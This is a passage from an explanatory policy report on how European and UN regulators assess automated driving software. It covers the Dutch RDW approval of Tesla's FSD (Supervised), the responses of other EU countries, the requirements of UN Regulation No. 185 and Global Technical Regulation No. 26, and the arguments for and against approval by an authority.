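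When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates, an RDW employee answered that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of Tesla's process. Of RDW's replies, this one matters most for a learned component, because an update can replace the learned model. RDW's 1,000 test runs apply to the new version only if somebody has checked how Tesla decides that an update is safe.

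RDW publicly contradicted Tesla at least once. In late 2025, Tesla announced that RDW had committed to approving FSD in February 2026. According to ArenaEV's *Tesla's self-driving dreams hit regulatory potholes and licensing dead ends*, RDW denied this and said February was Tesla's deadline for demonstrating the system's safety. RDW approved the system two months after that deadline.

Tesla had more success in keeping the evidence confidential. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that Tesla began pressing RDW in late 2024 to keep the documents secret. RDW replied to Reuters that publishing its reasons would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Experts on European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

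### How other countries decided

Other countries could wait for the EU vote or recognise the Dutch approval straight away. Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to recognise it. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reports that Greece's government announced a bill to do the same in May. ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)* (2026), a letter urging nearly all the remaining governments to ask for evidence before accepting the approval, reports that Belgium and Denmark had also accepted it by 12 June. By October eight EU countries, including the Netherlands, allowed the system.

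The Nordic countries other than Denmark were more hesitant. When RDW presented its approval to the EU committee on 5 May, Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter driving and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads buyers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against the system because of how it handles speed limits. Finland's agency, Traficom (2026), announced that it was assessing the system's safety "particularly in Finnish conditions". A second review of this kind is sensible because even a thorough Dutch review may have included little driving on packed snow.

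In June the Finnish agency expected the vote in October, but ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date. Tesla has meanwhile renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" and reduced the speed margin, which partly addresses two of the Nordic objections.

The eight approvals are weaker evidence than eight independent assessments would be. Reuters found that other countries' regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research. If RDW overlooked a fault, a country that read only RDW's summary would probably overlook it too.

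### Two UN regulations for driverless vehicles

The rules that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2026 apply to automated driving systems, including those that let a person look away from the road but sometimes ask them to take over. They do not cover FSD (Supervised), because it is driver assistance. The forum adopted much the same technical requirements under two treaties, because some countries use type approval and others, such as the United States, do not.

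| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Governments can approve vehicles under it and recognise each other's approvals | Each government starts its own process to put all or part of it into national law |
| How a country can stay out | By notifying the UN that it disagrees or will not apply the regulation from the start | By explaining in writing why it can't adopt the regulation |
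| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The formal notice of Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. Under the ordinary timetable, that cannot happen before the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, which does not match the notice.

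Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind a carmaker until a country writes it into its own law. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*ADS*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a member can adopt parts of the regulation without adopting the whole. The United States could therefore require a safety case without requiring an authority to approve it, much as the SELF DRIVE Act would.

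### What a maker must show

Both regulations require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods with a pass mark. This makes the rules flexible and leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment.

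| Requirement | What the maker provides | What the assessor must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence about the whole driving task | Whether the evidence is strong enough |
| Safety management system | Procedures for development, production and use, which auditors examine | Whether staff follow them in practice |
| Credible tests | Reasons to trust the simulations, track tests and road tests | How closely a simulator must match reality |
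| "Competent and careful" driver | A definition of that driver and a method of comparison | Whether the definition is demanding enough |
| Confirmatory tests | A system for others to test | Which tests to run, and how many |
| In-service reporting | Data on performance after release | When a pattern justifies action |

The safety case has to cover normal driving, critical situations such as a child running into the road, and failures of the system's parts. It therefore deals directly with how the software drives, unlike the equipment rules in American law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that the safety management system needs periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Such an audit might have caught Cruise's practice of leaving a crash report to a paralegal who did not know the main fact.

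The credibility requirement addresses the largest weakness in SMIRK's safety case, which relied on one simulator for training and testing. Suppose a car stops an average of two metres short of a dummy child on a test track, but four metres short in the simulator. The simulator overstates the gap, so a simulated stop with one metre to spare might be a collision on a real road. The maker would have to correct the simulator or allow for the error before using thousands of simulated passes as evidence.

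The standard of a "competent and careful" driver sounds stricter than a standard based on the average driver. If people averaged four injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers three, a system with 3.5 would beat the average and still fail the standard. But official guidance lets the maker choose how to define the careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a text under which makers may use a model of a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination, and "no single approach is presumed better". They must explain their choice and select any data on human drivers carefully. Waymo's model of an unimpaired, attentive driver could probably serve as such a reference, but so could a much weaker one if the assessor accepted it.

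Confirmatory tests let an authority check a sample of the maker's claims on a real vehicle. They can expose a false claim but, as the arithmetic for RDW's 1,000 runs suggests, they can't establish a very low crash rate. They work best when the authority picks the scenarios and the maker does not know them in advance. Otherwise the maker can train a learned component on the test scenarios.

After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must store safety data. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has proposed also monitoring signs of danger such as near misses. Its October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and the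 time to collision scored 0.832. Both are better candidates for warning signs than honking. But cars get close together just before they collide, so part of the score may reflect crashes already under way, much as Epic's model flagged sepsis after doctors had begun to treat it.

### Rules for learned components, still to come

The regulations cover learned components mostly by implication. NHTSA lists six parts of the draft: driving, interactions with users, the manufacturer's procedures, testing, the safety case and monitoring. There is no separate part on training data or learned models. Makers of modular systems and of single models such as SimLingo have to argue for the same conclusion, and each maker decides what evidence to offer.

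Some of the detail still helps. One annex lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that a system may meet, and an assessor could use such a list to ask whether the verification data contain enough examples of each. (A group called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts questioned whether a car would then have to respond to insects.)

Japan wants to go further for single-model systems. In an October 2026 paper, it raises three concerns: outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the drafting group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and then amend the text. The group plans its next phase of work for 2026–2028, so a company could get approval for a single-model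 system before any such requirements exist.

Other gaps match failures described earlier. British papers for the same meeting include the questions of what a vehicle should do after stopping because of a collision, which Cruise's car got badly wrong, and whether there should be rules for a vehicle that does not receive the expected remote help. A European Commission paper lists tests of a safety case's suitability among the subjects that need more work.

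In November the forum received a guidance document covering safety cases, simulations and audits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which was meant to explain the rules "without introducing new obligations". Guidance can make assessors in different countries more consistent, but a maker that disagrees with it may be able to argue that the regulation itself requires less.

### The case for and against authority review

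The main advantage of type approval is that the authority can ask for evidence while the maker still needs its consent. Hospital researchers and crash statisticians have no comparable power over a carmaker. RDW could inspect Tesla's data collection and run its own tests, and Tesla could not sell the system in the Netherlands until RDW was satisfied. NHTSA, by contrast, had to question Tesla about the Cybercab after the service had begun. An authority can also attach conditions to an approval, as RDW did by requiring monthly reports, and tighten or withdraw them as evidence accumulates.

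The value of an approval depends on the authority's expertise. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and parts, but judging a learned driving model is new and difficult. The UN regulation sets competence requirements for authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to countries that recognise another country's approval, Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A country may therefore have to recognise an approval that nobody in its own government can check.

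The maker also chooses which authority to apply to. An authority that charges for its work has some reason to keep applicants happy, because if it is strict it may lose them to another country's authority. There is no proof that Tesla chose RDW for leniency. The company already had a relationship with RDW, which approved its Autopilot in 2015 through a process that Swedish officials later said relied on a legal loophole. The simplest protection would be to collect the fees centrally and assign each application to an authority.

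An authority that has approved a system has a reputation to defend. RDW now monitors the system that it approved and is promoting across the EU, and it decides which incidents are relevant. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) notes that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and did not approve the cars involved. A similar European body could examine both the crash and the approval.

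Secrecy makes all these problems worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a review was careful. The Dutch review may well have been, and RDW could make that easier to believe by publishing its test scenarios with the number of failures in each, its definition of a relevant incident, and the totals from Tesla's monthly reports. Tesla wouldn't have to reveal its source code or training data, and Sweden, Finland and the other undecided countries would have evidence to check before they vote.
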